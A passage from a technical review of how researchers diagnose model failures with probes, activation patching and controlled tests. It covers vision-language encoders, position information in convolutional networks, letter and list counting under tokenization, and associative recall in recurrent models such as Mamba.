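| Phi-3.5, CLIP | Line crossings | 99.47% | 99.58% | 33.14% |
| Phi-3.5, CLIP | Two circles | 99.82% | 99.73% | 73.21% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, SigLIP | Line crossings | 100% | 100% | 37.78% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, SigLIP | Two circles | 100% | 100% | 83.63% |

The probes showed that neither the encoder nor the connector had lost the answer on these two tasks. This contradicted the first suspicion of Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, who concluded that the language models fail to turn the available information into correct answers. Their conclusion is also supported by a comparison of two LLaVA-OneVision models with the same type and size of encoder. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, was much better at naming circled letters than the one with 0.5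 billion.

The comparison between probe and model is not quite fair, though, because each probe was trained on thousands of labelled drawings of the same kind as those in the test, while the language model had no such training. The results therefore don't show whether the language model is unable to use the information or just never learned to. Inoculation by fine-tuning is meant to distinguish these two cases.

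A probe's success can also depend on the examples it was trained on. Probes trained on circles that almost touched or barely overlapped scored 100% on pairs with larger gaps or overlaps. Probes trained on those easier pairs did poorly on the close ones. A tester who had trained only on easy pairs could have concluded that the encoder loses small gaps.

Other studies have found similar differences between what a model's image vectors contain and what it answers. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, showed that information easily recovered from an encoder's intermediate layers may not influence the model's answers. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes on the encoder, the connector and the language model's output, and compared the probes' results with the model's answers on object recognition, spatial relations and counting. *Blinded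 by Language* reports that vision-language models recognise objects 10 to 15% less accurately than their encoders do, partly because some answers are in the wrong format. The same models do better than their encoders on counting and relations between objects.

### When prior knowledge competes with the image

Some failures seem to come from patterns a model learned in training. In one BlindTest task, models count overlapping circles in drawings that contain five to nine of them. When a drawing had more than five and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the number wrong, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time. The arrangement resembles the Olympic logo, which has five rings. Blurred image vectors alone would be more likely to produce a range of wrong numbers. But the encoder might represent the drawing as the Olympic logo, so the answers don't show which part of the model introduces the bias toward five.

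Li and colleagues tested the language model's contribution to failures on MMVP more directly. Their method calculates the probability of each next word with and without the image, then favours words that the image makes more likely. The probabilities without the image show what the language model would say from the question alone. The method improved LLaVA-1.5's score by 6%, about as much as adding DINOv2's vectors had in Tong and colleagues' experiment. This weakens the argument that the DINOv2 improvement proves CLIP lost the information, because a change that adds no information about the image produced a similar improvement.

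### What a probe can establish

A probe can reach a high score by memorising its training items. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this in language networks. The tester gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels, which it can do only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on random labels, its selectivity is 5 points, and the 97% is little evidence of how the network organises the feature. If it scored 60% on random labels instead, its selectivity would be 37 points.

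Testing probes on new combinations is another protection. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read the coordinates of a point on an 8-by-8 grid. The training images covered every row and column but only 48 of the 64 positions. The test used the other 16, so a probe that had only memorised positions would have failed.

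What a probe's result shows also depends on the probe's complexity. An image's pixels contain all the information the encoder receives about it, so a large enough network trained on the pixels could answer the questions. Likewise, a very powerful probe might recover a feature that is too entangled with other features in the vectors for the language model to be expected to use it. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, but as Tartaglini and colleagues note, if a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

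A successful probe does not show how the model uses the information, because the probe may rely on features that the model does not use. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the answer changes.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another. Tartaglini and colleagues applied it to three vision-language models using FUGU, a set of 3,968 questions about scatter plots, such as a question about the position of a red square.

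1. Run the model on a source plot and save the encoder's vectors at a chosen layer.
2. Run it with the same question on a target plot in which the square is somewhere else.
3. At that layer, replace the target's vectors with the saved ones, but only at the patches that contain the square in either plot.
4. Let the model finish and check whether it gives the square's position in the source plot.

If the answer changes in this way, the replaced vectors carry information that the model uses. If a probe can read the new position from those vectors but the answer stays the same, the information is there but the model isn't using it, at least not from those patches.

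At the first layer, replacing the vectors of the data points changed the answer every time. This is expected, since the rest of each plot is nearly identical and the swap amounts to exchanging one image for the other. At deeper layers, replacing only those vectors worked less often, while replacing the whole layer still worked better than replacing either the data-point patches or the remaining patches alone. The encoder had spread the information over many patches, so probing only the patch under the red square at a deep layer could miss information held in other patches.

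The three models answered between 55% and 69.3% of FUGU's questions correctly. All of them counted correctly every time when there was one point and failed every time when there were 16. Tartaglini and colleagues found that probes could read the correct coordinates from the encoder even when the model gave a wrong answer. They traced the fault to the transfer of information from the encoder to the language model. Adding the correct coordinates to the prompt helped with questions about one or a few points, which suggests that the language model could do the arithmetic. For questions about many points, such as correlations and clusters, the coordinates generally made the answers worse.

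Fine-tuning on FUGU did not bring the models to perfect scores. This partly answers the objection to BlindTest, since these models were trained on the tasks. Tartaglini and colleagues take the remaining errors as a sign of fundamental limits in the architecture, but the training may have been inadequate.

### Bounding the share of unused information

The studies above show that some failures occur because the model doesn't use information it has encoded. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many. The researchers asked two models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph, and used a probe to examine each wrong answer. The 6,074 photographs come from a collection in which people had marked the objects and labelled their attributes.

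Veikherman and colleagues probed the patch vectors inside the language model. These vectors cannot depend on the question, because the patches come before it in the input. The model's output layer normally turns the final vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The researchers applied it to the patch vectors from every layer, a technique known as the logit lens. For a yellow car, they calculated what share of the words for other colours ranked below "yellow" at each patch, then averaged this over the patches inside the car's outline. A simple classifier combined the averages from all layers into a yes-or-no decision on whether the vectors supported "yellow". In a second probe, they used the attention from the word "car" to the patches to check whether the model had located the car.

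Given a random attribute that an object has and a random one it lacks, the combined probe ranked the first higher 95% of the time for LLaVA and 91% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. Because the probe makes mistakes, the share of the model's errors in which the probe detects the right answer may be higher or lower than the true share in which the information was present but unused. Veikherman and colleagues therefore derived bounds on the true share.

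Consider only the questions that the model got wrong, and let u be the share of them in which the vectors contain enough information for the right answer. Let m be the share in which the probe fails to detect that information. These misses come from two groups:

$$m = P(\text{miss} \mid \text{present})\, u + P(\text{miss} \mid \text{absent})\,(1 - u)$$

Nobody can observe P(miss | absent) directly, because nobody knows in which cases the information is absent. Veikherman and colleagues substitute a quantity they can measure. They add noise to the object in each image, weak enough that a person can still tell the answer, and record the share $m_-$ in which the probe now misses. They assume that the probe misses absent information at least as often as it misses information in the noisy images, so that $P(\text{miss} \mid \text{absent}) \ge m_-$. The first term in the equation cannot be negative.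 Therefore

$$m \ge m_-(1 - u), \qquad \text{so} \qquad u \ge 1 - \frac{m}{m_-}$$

The upper bound works the same way. Let d be the share of errors in which the probe detects the information, and $d_+$ the share after an edit that makes the object stand out by blurring everything around it. If the probe detects information that is present at least as often as it does in the edited images, then $d \ge d_+ u$, and

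$$u \le \frac{d}{d_+}$$

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and the probe detects the right answer in 80 of them and misses it in 20. With noise it misses the answer in 50, and with the surroundings blurred it detects the answer in 90. We assume that the probe misses at least half of the cases in which the information is absent, so 20 misses mean there are at most 40 such cases. The information is therefore present in at least $1 - 0.20/0.50 = 60\%$ of the errors and at most $0.80/0.90 \approx 89\%$.

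For the real models, Veikherman and colleagues estimated that unused information accounted for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. The upper bounds were less informative, because blurring the surroundings improved detection only a little.

The lower bounds depend on the assumption about noise. The reported figures imply that the probe missed the answer in about 69% of LLaVA's errors and 77% of Qwen's when the images were noisy. It may miss the answer less often when the information is truly absent. Suppose the encoder has recorded that an object is a banana but not what colour it is. The vectors may still rank "yellow" highly because bananas are usually yellow, so the probe would report colour information that isn't there. Noise hides the banana as well as its colour, which removes this cue and makes the probe miss more often.

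The table shows how the lower bounds would change if the probe missed absent information less often than Veikherman and colleagues assume.

| Share of absent information that the probe misses | Lower bound, LLaVA | Lower bound, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed (about 69% and 77%) | 77.5% | 61.0% |
| 50% | 69% | 40% |
| 30% | 48% | 0% |

It is thus fairly certain that most of LLaVA's errors involve unused information, but less certain for Qwen. The probe's high accuracy doesn't settle the matter, because the team could check the probe only against the attributes that objects have or lack, not against those the encoder had failed to record.

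The probe's definition of support is also loose. If the vectors rank "green" first and "blue" second for a blue car, "blue" still beats nine of the ten other colours, so the probe may count the colour as encoded even though the top-ranked colour is wrong. "Distorted representation" would describe such a case more accurately than "unused information".

Veikherman and colleagues tested their diagnosis by increasing the language model's attention to the patches inside the object's outline, multiplying their weight by about 7.4 before rescaling. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had detected the right answer and 12% of the other errors. It also made 4.74% of the correct answers wrong. The difference between the two correction rates is good evidence that the probe distinguishes two kinds of error. But about three quarters of the errors in which the probe had detected the right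 answer remained, so too little attention to the object is at most part of the explanation.

### The remaining case against encoders

Given these lower bounds, information could still be lost in up to 22.5% of LLaVA's errors and 39% of Qwen's. The questions also suit encoders, since a single patch can reveal that a table is red or wooden. A table's shape depends on its whole outline, and the probe was least accurate on shape. The study did not test orientation, counting or viewpoint, which are among the patterns in MMVP.

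*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that the similarity between CLIP's summary vector for an image and the labels of the objects in it falls as the number of objects rises. With more than six to eight objects, the summary vector is no closer to those labels than the vectors of random noise are. This is a weakness for any system that relies on the summary vector, but it doesn't show that the patch vectors lack information about the objects.

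Better encoders can also improve a complete vision-language model. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) compared LLaVA models built on the original CLIP encoder and on one retrained to tell correct chart captions from similar wrong ones. The retrained encoder gave much better results early in fine-tuning, but its advantage shrank as fine-tuning continued. Both models also improved on charts that the retrained CLIP matched to the wrong caption, so the language model was learning to use details that caption matching had not revealed. The retrained encoder therefore helped at least partly by letting the language model learn more quickly to use information that the original encoder had already preserved.

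Developers sometimes train the encoder too. *RL Makes MLLMs See Better than SFT* argues that researchers have neglected how training changes the encoder inside a vision-language model, and reports that reinforcement learning outperforms supervised fine-tuning on questions that depend heavily on the image. If training has changed the encoder, a comparison with the original CLIP no longer shows what the language model contributes.

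### Why the tests disagree

The main studies examined different vectors, read them in different ways and used different kinds of images.

| Study | Vectors | Method of reading | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | summary vector | cosine similarity | pairs selected for similar CLIP vectors |
| Li and colleagues | patch vectors | language model with 7 billion parameters | mostly photographs that differ in one spatial relation |
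| Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues | average of patch vectors | linear probe trained on the task | drawings of lines and circles |
| Tartaglini and colleagues | encoder and language-model layers | linear probes and patching | scatter plots |
| Veikherman and colleagues | patch vectors inside the language model | vocabulary ranks and attention | photographs with marked objects |

The choice of test images has a large effect on the results. Tong and colleagues picked images for which they already suspected an encoder fault, so MMVP should contain more such faults than ordinary photographs do, and it can't show how often encoders cause failures in general. BlindTest has the opposite bias because its drawings have only a few shapes on a plain background, which leaves little other detail to interfere with a linear probe.

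The part of the system that leaves information "unused" also differs between studies. In Li and colleagues' experiment, CLIP's caption matching fails to use the patch vectors, while LLaVA-1.5's language model uses them successfully. In BlindTest, the language model fails to use the information. Both results can hold for the same encoder, and both are consistent with the finding that its summary vector poorly distinguishes left from right.

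The disagreement over MMVP remains unresolved, because LLaVA-1.5 still fails most of its pairs and the reason can't be determined from high similarity. Probes on the patch vectors could test whether the encoder has lost the details that distinguish the paired images, but MMVP is too small to train them. Its 300 questions cover nine patterns, about 33 each, whereas the BlindTest probes needed thousands of images for a single question about circles or lines.

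## Whether an input feature was ever represented: positions and letters

Researchers use probes and patching to look for information inside a network after it has processed its input. Some failures may start earlier, because the input doesn't represent a feature, such as the position of each token. To test for this, researchers supply the feature that seems to be missing and check whether the failure disappears. They can add it to the input as extra numbers and retrain the network, or rewrite the input to make it explicit for an already trained network.

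If supplying a feature fixes the failure, the feature was useful, but this does not prove that its absence caused the failure, because the network may already have had the feature in a form that was harder to use. If the failure remains, the feature may be irrelevant, or the network may need something else as well. Both problems arose in the debates over positions in images and letters in words.

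### Coordinates and pixels

A convolutional image network applies the same small filters across an image. If an object moves, a filter's response moves with it but otherwise stays the same. This helps the network recognise a cat anywhere in a photograph, but it suggests that the network may have trouble with tasks that depend on location. *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution* (Liu, Lehman and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a task that depends only on location. The network receives two coordinates, x and y, and must light up the matching pixel on a 64-by-64 grid.

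The team divided their 3,136 positions into training and test sets in two ways. In the uniform split, they trained on a random 80% and tested on the rest, so test pixels had training pixels nearby. In the quadrant split, they trained on three quarters of the grid and tested on the remaining quarter.

Their fix, CoordConv, gives the filters two extra input grids, one containing each pixel's row number and the other its column number, both scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If training sets the weights on these grids to zero, the layer is an ordinary convolution.

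| | Ordinary convolution | CoordConv |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, uniform split | 86% at best | 100% |
| Test accuracy, quadrant split | almost 0% | 100% |
| Number of weights | about 200,000 | about 7,500 |
| Training time | over an hour | 10 to 20 seconds |

The reverse task, giving the coordinates of a single lit pixel, was also hard. One ordinary network had an average error of less than half a pixel on the uniform split but failed completely on the quadrant split. Another got within about five pixels on the quadrant split but did poorly on the uniform one. A CoordConv network with 900 weights did well on both splits.

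Liu, Lehman and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Ordinary networks with 50,000 to 1.6 million weights all fell short, as did networks trained with many different learning rates. A gap in the training data could explain the quadrant result but not the uniform one. The team concluded that convolution has a "generic inability" to convert between coordinates and pixels.

Two details make it doubtful that the ordinary networks had no representation of position. First, one of these networks lit the right pixel for 99.6% of its training positions in the quadrant split, so it must have had some way of telling positions apart, though it had difficulty extending what it had learned to new positions. Second, the two designs differed in more than the coordinate grids. The ordinary network built up its image through six enlarging layers, while the CoordConv network used filters one pixel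 wide.

In *Autopsy of a deep learning paper*, Piekniewski (2018) objected that the coordinate grids make the task trivial, and showed that a hand-built network can use them to find the lit pixel without training. Suppose the image is 100 pixels wide and the lit pixel, with value 1, is in column p.

1. Multiply the image by 100 and subtract the grid of column numbers. The lit pixel becomes 100 − p, and every other pixel becomes zero or negative.
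2. Set the negative values to zero and add up all the pixels. The total is 100 − p.
3. Subtract the total from 100, which leaves p.

CoordConv's success on this task is weak evidence about other tasks, because the coordinates leave the network so little work to do. The team's results on other tasks were mixed. Adding a CoordConv layer to a network that classifies photographs raised accuracy by 0.04%, which was not statistically significant. That is unsurprising, because an object's name rarely depends on its position. In a network that draws boxes around digits scattered over a canvas, CoordConv improved the overlap with the correct boxes by 24%. Agents that play Atari games did better with CoordConv on six of nine games.

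### Position information from the image border

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether ordinary convolutional networks lack position information. They froze the weights of two networks trained to classify photographs, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and trained a one-layer probe to turn each network's internal activity into a map whose values rise steadily from left to right, whatever the image shows. The table gives the correlation between the probe's map and the correct one, where 1 is perfect.

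| Input to the probe | Photographs | Blank white images |
|---|---|---|
| The image alone | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A blank image contains no objects that could indicate left or right, so the networks must supply the position information. Islam, Jia and Bruce traced much of it to zero-padding, a frame of zeros that many networks add around the input to each layer so that the output keeps its size. Removing the padding from VGG-16 lowered the correlation on photographs from 0.74 to 0.38. Part of that drop may be due to damage to the network, because its weights were trained with padding. Adding a two-pixel-wide frame of zeros to the probe that receives only the image gave cleaner evidence, raising its correlation from 0.01 to 0.40.

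Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, explained how an image's border can reveal position. A filter that copies every pixel one place to the left moves a bright pixel in the first column out of the image, but keeps a bright pixel anywhere else. If the network then takes the largest value in the output, a step meant to discard location, the result is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. In their experiment, a network with a single five-by-five filter perfectly distinguished a patch in the top left corner from the same patch in the bottom right.

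Stacking layers carries the effect further inwards. ResNet-18 could still tell the two locations apart when they were 128 pixels from the border, and no pixel in a standard 224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from an edge. A follow-up by Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), *Position, Padding and Predictions*, found that padding with zeros supplies more position information than other common methods, such as mirroring the image at its edges. It also found that this information can help a network label every region of an image but can hurt its ability to recognise textures.

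These findings contradict the claim that convolutional networks cannot represent where things are, so the failures on the coordinate task need a narrower explanation. The networks probably represented position too coarsely or irregularly to identify an exact pixel, or to apply a learned rule in an untrained part of the grid. Probing the networks that failed could test this, but the padding studies examined other networks.

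The broad explanation is still in use. *Parameter conditioned interpretable U-Net surrogate model for data-driven predictions of convection-diffusion-reaction processes* (2026) adds coordinate grids to a network that predicts physical processes, on the grounds that standard convolutional networks "can not inherently distinguish spatial positions". That reason is out of date, but the grids may well help, since conditions at the boundary matter in such processes.

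### Letters inside tokens

Language models became known for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", and the most popular explanation was that they had no representation of the word's letters. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually merges characters that often occur together. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The model looks up a vector for "berry" but isn't given the token's spelling.

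The merging doesn't have to lose the letter counts, however. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens:

$$\#_r(\text{strawberry}) = \#_r(\text{st}) + \#_r(\text{raw}) + \#_r(\text{berry}) = 0 + 1 + 2 = 3$$

The vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add them up. A model that miscounts may not have learned which letters a token contains, or it may have learned them but fail to add up the counts.

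### Separating the letters

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, tested the tokenizer's effect without access to the model's weights. They generated random strings of the letters a and b, such as "abbab", and wrote each string in four ways: unchanged, with spaces between the letters, with commas and spaces, and with each letter in its own quotation marks. Only the last format reliably gives every letter its own token. They asked GPT-4o mini to count one of the letters, either by answering directly or by writing out a running count first. Each score for the letter a covers 1,000 strings.

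| Format and way of answering | 10–20 letters | 30–40 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Unseparated, direct answer | 30.1% | 6.4% |
| Letters in quotation marks, direct answer | 50.7% | 7.9% |
| Unseparated, running count | 45.7% | 2.0% |
| Letters in quotation marks, running count | 96.8% | 56.1% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that tokenization greatly affects counting, but their figures also show that separating the letters is not enough. On the longer strings, separation alone added 1.5 points and the running count alone subtracted 4.4, but together they added 49.7. The model needed both visible letters and a procedure for counting them, so testing either repair alone would have made it look unimportant.

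In the longer unseparated strings, every wrong count of the letter a was too low, which fits the explanation that the model could not detect some letters. Accuracy still varied by letter when the letters were separated. In strings of 80 to 100 letters, each in quotation marks, the model counted z correctly 61.6% of the time and e 51.9%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the vectors for common letters carry other meanings that interfere with the count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did better with separated letters, but it did best with the comma format, possibly because the quotation marks made its running count too long.

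### Real words

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, reached the opposite conclusion, that tokenization does not explain why models miscount letters. They asked nine models how often a letter occurs in each of 500 English words. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell when they inserted dashes, spaces or commas between the letters and, in a further test, when they made the tokenizer give each letter its own token. Reasoning before answering helped much more, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 82.4% to nearly 100%.

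The success of reasoning is weaker evidence against tokenization as the cause of counting errors than it seems. In an example from Xu and Ma, Llama 3 said that "confusable" has two a's when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it spelled the word as "c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e" and then counted correctly. Spelling out a word gives the model the missing letters as well as a procedure for counting them.

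Forcing single-letter tokens on a trained model is not a clean test either. It exposes the letters but may make the words harder to process, because the model has learned to read them in larger pieces. Comparing models trained from the start with different tokenizers would be fairer.

The low scores may also have had little to do with letters. The letter in question always occurred at least once in the word, and 1.22 times on average, so the correct answer was "1" for at least about 78% of the words. A program that always answered "1" would have beaten eight of the nine models. Llama 3 scored 34.6%, so at least about two thirds of its errors were on letters that occur only once, which require no adding up. Its score ranged from 22.4% to 55.4% depending on how the question was worded, so some of its failures came from how it responded to the question, regardless of the spelling information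 it had.

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, asked eight models to count how often each letter occurred in each of 10,000 words, and marked a word wrong if any count was wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and most of the other models failed on more than half. Across the models, the correlation between errors and the number of tokens in a word ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, while the correlation between errors and the number of repeated letters ranged from 0.45 to 0.72. The models seldom listed letters that were not in the word, and when a letter occurred twice, they made about as many errors whether both copies were in one token or in two.

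Fu and colleagues concluded that the models can recognise letters but mainly struggle to count them. But the study did not change the tokenization, and the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much a tokenizer hides about a word's letters. A single token hides more about a ten-letter word than five tokens do, so the tokenization explanation doesn't predict that errors will increase with the number of tokens.

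A model may also miscount repeated letters for more than one reason. It may have learned which letters "berry" contains but not that "r" occurs twice, which would still be a missing representation. Or it may be biased towards the answer "1", since most letters in a word occur once. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found such a bias in versions of Gemma and Qwen, which overwhelmingly gave one fixed answer, typically "1". Llama models instead spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts.

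### Why the three studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the test material. A model has had many chances to learn the spelling of common words, but few to learn the spelling of a token such as "abaa" in a random string, so separating the letters gives it more new information in a random string than in a common word.

How the model is asked to answer also matters. Zhang and colleagues got their largest improvements with separated letters when they also told the model to keep a running count, while Xu and Ma tested separated letters with their ordinary question. This can't fully explain the difference in results, because separation also added 20.6 points to GPT-4o mini's direct answers about strings of 10 to 20 letters, while Xu and Ma saw no noticeable improvement on words of 3 to 18 letters.

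Later work supports the view that models learn something about the letters in their tokens. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) looked for letter counts in 16 models and compared the results with a floor, the score that shortcuts alone could reach. In the first version of the test, the results exceeded the floor in only two models. The test items were flawed because a letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so word length revealed much of the answer and raised the floor. With rebuilt items, the results exceeded the floor in 14 models when the prompt contained three examples and in all 16 when it contained none. About half of the signal above the floor remained when the researchers left out the question, so some of the information about letter counts comes with the word itself.

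### Counting items that are already visible

Counting the items in a list removes the problem of hidden letters, because spaces separate the items. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked for a single number. Some lists contained common words. Others contained random strings, which took about four times as many tokens per item. All seven models scored 7 to 24 points higher on the random strings than on common words, the opposite of what we would expect if splitting items into more tokens made counting harder. Results for four of the models follow.

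| Model | Common words | Random strings | Most frequent wrong answers (common words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | 12, 14, 8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | 10, 11, 12 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | 11, 8, 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | 11, 10, 12 |

The random strings were also more distinctive than the words, which may have made them easier to keep apart. The result shows that extra tokens don't always make counting harder, but tokenization may still have an effect. The result also has limited relevance to "strawberry", where counting is difficult because one token contains several of the letters to be counted.

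The errors clustered on numbers that each model seemed to be biased towards. With common words, Qwen 2.5 32B was right on every 10-item list but only 5% of 11-item lists, for which it usually answered "12". 99% of Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were too low. A general difficulty in keeping track of longer lists would not explain why one extra item made Qwen fail or why different models were biased towards different numbers.

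Ait Hou and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the vector from which each model produces its answer. When the model was wrong, the probe still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. In most of these failures, the vector contained the true count but the model did not use it. Asking three of the models to list the items before giving a number raised their accuracy to 97% to 100%.

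Changing the network directly worked less well. Reversing and halving the output of one late layer corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, although Gemma made the same kind of error. In Qwen, the change also broke 182 answers while fixing only 84.

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are not a guide to how the strongest models of 2026 perform. GPT-4o's near-perfect score with reasoning suggests that stronger models should have little trouble with letters in ordinary words when they spell the word out first. But training for reasoning does not guarantee accurate counting. A Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted only 45% of the common-word lists correctly, and it too tended to replace odd numbers with even ones.

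## Fixed-size memory: recall tests for recurrent language models

Language models often need to repeat something from earlier in a text. If an article has mentioned Tim Rice, a model that reads "Tim" again should predict "Rice". A Transformer can look the name up, because its attention layers store a key vector to match against and a value vector to read out for every earlier token. The memory and the computation needed for each new token therefore grow with the length of the text.

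Recurrent language models, including state-space models such as Mamba, keep a state of fixed size and update it after every token. This reduces the computation needed to process long texts, but the state has to hold whatever later predictions will depend on, before the later text shows what that is. Many researchers therefore expected these models to have trouble with recall. Bahdanau and colleagues had similarly blamed the fixed-length vector for problems in translation, and others blame compressed messages for problems in graph networks.

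### How much a fixed state can hold

Suppose a text pairs each of four letters with a digit from 0 to 7. There are $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible lists, and it takes 12 bits to tell them apart. A state of 10 bits has only 1,024 possible settings, so a model with that state can answer every question correctly for at most a quarter of the lists, however well its developers train it. The bound that Kuratov and colleagues gave for a single vector applies here too: a state of S numbers with b bits each can hold the values of n keys, each with m equally likely values, only if

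$$n \log_2 m \le S b$$

In the recall task from *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026), each value is one of 4,096 tokens, which takes 12 bits to store. A state of 64 by 64 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, so it could hold at most 5,461 such values.

Recurrent layers cannot easily use all of that room. Linear attention, a common type, adds the product of each value vector v and key vector k to a matrix M, and reads a value by multiplying M by its key. If the keys have length 1,

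$$M = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top, \qquad M k_i = v_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\, v_j$$

The last sum is interference from the other pairs. It is guaranteed to be zero only if all the keys are at right angles to each other, and a 64-dimensional space can hold at most 64 such keys. Better update rules reduce the interference, but no 64-by-64 matrix can return more than 64 arbitrary value vectors exactly. Later layers can correct small errors, so the practical limit for such a matrix is between 64 and 5,461 pairs and depends on what the network has learned.

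### Tracing an average gap to a slice

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared attention with gated convolutions by training 17 language models with five architectures on the Pile, a text collection. Gated convolutions mix tokens using long filters and then multiply the result by a transformed copy of the input. They include RWKV, which most people describe as recurrent. The team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next tokens a higher probability. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability of those tokens. The best gated convolutions had perplexity up to 2.1 points higher than attention.

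To locate the gap, the team defined a recall slice. It contains the second token of every bigram (a pair of neighbouring tokens) that has already occurred in the same text, unless the bigram occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data. The exception removes pairs such as "of the", which a model can complete without looking back. The slice makes up 6.4% of the tokens. Its share of the gap is

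$$\text{share} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{slice}} \times n_{\text{slice}}}{\Delta_{\text{all}} \times n_{\text{all}}}$$

where Δ is the difference in average loss between the two models and n the number of tokens. Suppose a slice has 5% of the tokens, the loss gap is 0.8 on the slice, and the gap over all tokens is 0.05. The slice contributes 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 to the overall gap, or 80% of it. The other 95% of tokens contribute 0.01, which is a gap of only about 0.011 per token.

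On average, the recall slice accounted for 82% of the gap. The perplexities of the smaller models show how much this varied.

| Model (millions of weights) | All tokens | Recall slice | Other tokens | Slice's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (125) | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 | – |
| Hyena (158) | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 | 100% |
| RWKV (169) | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 | 100% |
| H3 (168) | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 | 88.4% |
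| Long convolution without gating (128) | 16.98 | 25.62 | 16.46 | 40.1% |

Hyena and RWKV were slightly better than attention on the other tokens, so recall accounts for their whole deficit. They probably don't just have trouble with rare words, since the other tokens include rare bigrams on their first appearance. Model size alone doesn't explain the deficit either, since an attention model with 70 million weights had a perplexity of 2.41 on the recall slice, while a Hyena model 20 times its size had 3.43.

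The share shows how much of the gap would close if a model matched attention on the slice, but not why the model is worse there.

### A synthetic task that reproduces the gap

The result was surprising, because gated convolutions had already passed a synthetic test of recall. In that test, the model reads a list of key-value pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6", followed by a single key, and must give that key's value. The vocabulary typically had fewer than 50 tokens, and the query always appeared in the same position.

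Real text requires a model to recall several items at varying distances, with a much larger vocabulary. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore designed multi-query associative recall. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", the model might have to supply the values of A, C, F, E and B in turn. The tokens come from a vocabulary of 8,192. Two-layer attention networks with vectors of 64 numbers solved the task at every length from 64 to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens.

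The team's explanation was that a gated convolution uses the same filters for every input, whereas the distance between a key and its repetition changes from text to text. When the team computed the filters from the input to match the distances in each sequence, the required width hardly grew with length. Brösamle cites the study as evidence that fixed memory limits recall, although the team did not attribute its results simply to a shortage of memory.

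An experiment on real text supported the link to recall. The team added three attention layers to a model of about 360 million weights built from simple gated convolutions, and applied them only at selected tokens. This closed 85% of the gap to attention on the recall slice when the selected tokens had already occurred in the text, but none of it when they were chosen at random. At the smaller size, random selection closed about a third of the gap, so some of the benefit there came from having any attention at all.

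### Learning rates and the shape of the network

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, suspected that poor optimisation had exaggerated the difference. In more than 3,000 training runs, attention worked with a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba and Hyena scored near zero with most rates and almost perfectly with a few. *Zoology* had tried only four rates per architecture, so it could have missed the few that worked. With a finer search, Mamba solved multi-query recall on sequences much longer than its vectors, although Hyena still fell well short of attention when its vectors were small.

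The way researchers enlarge a model also matters. On a task that requires copying a whole string, Okpekpe and Orvieto compared these networks:

| Network | Layers | Width | Weights (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 12 | 1,024 | 150 | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 | 100% |

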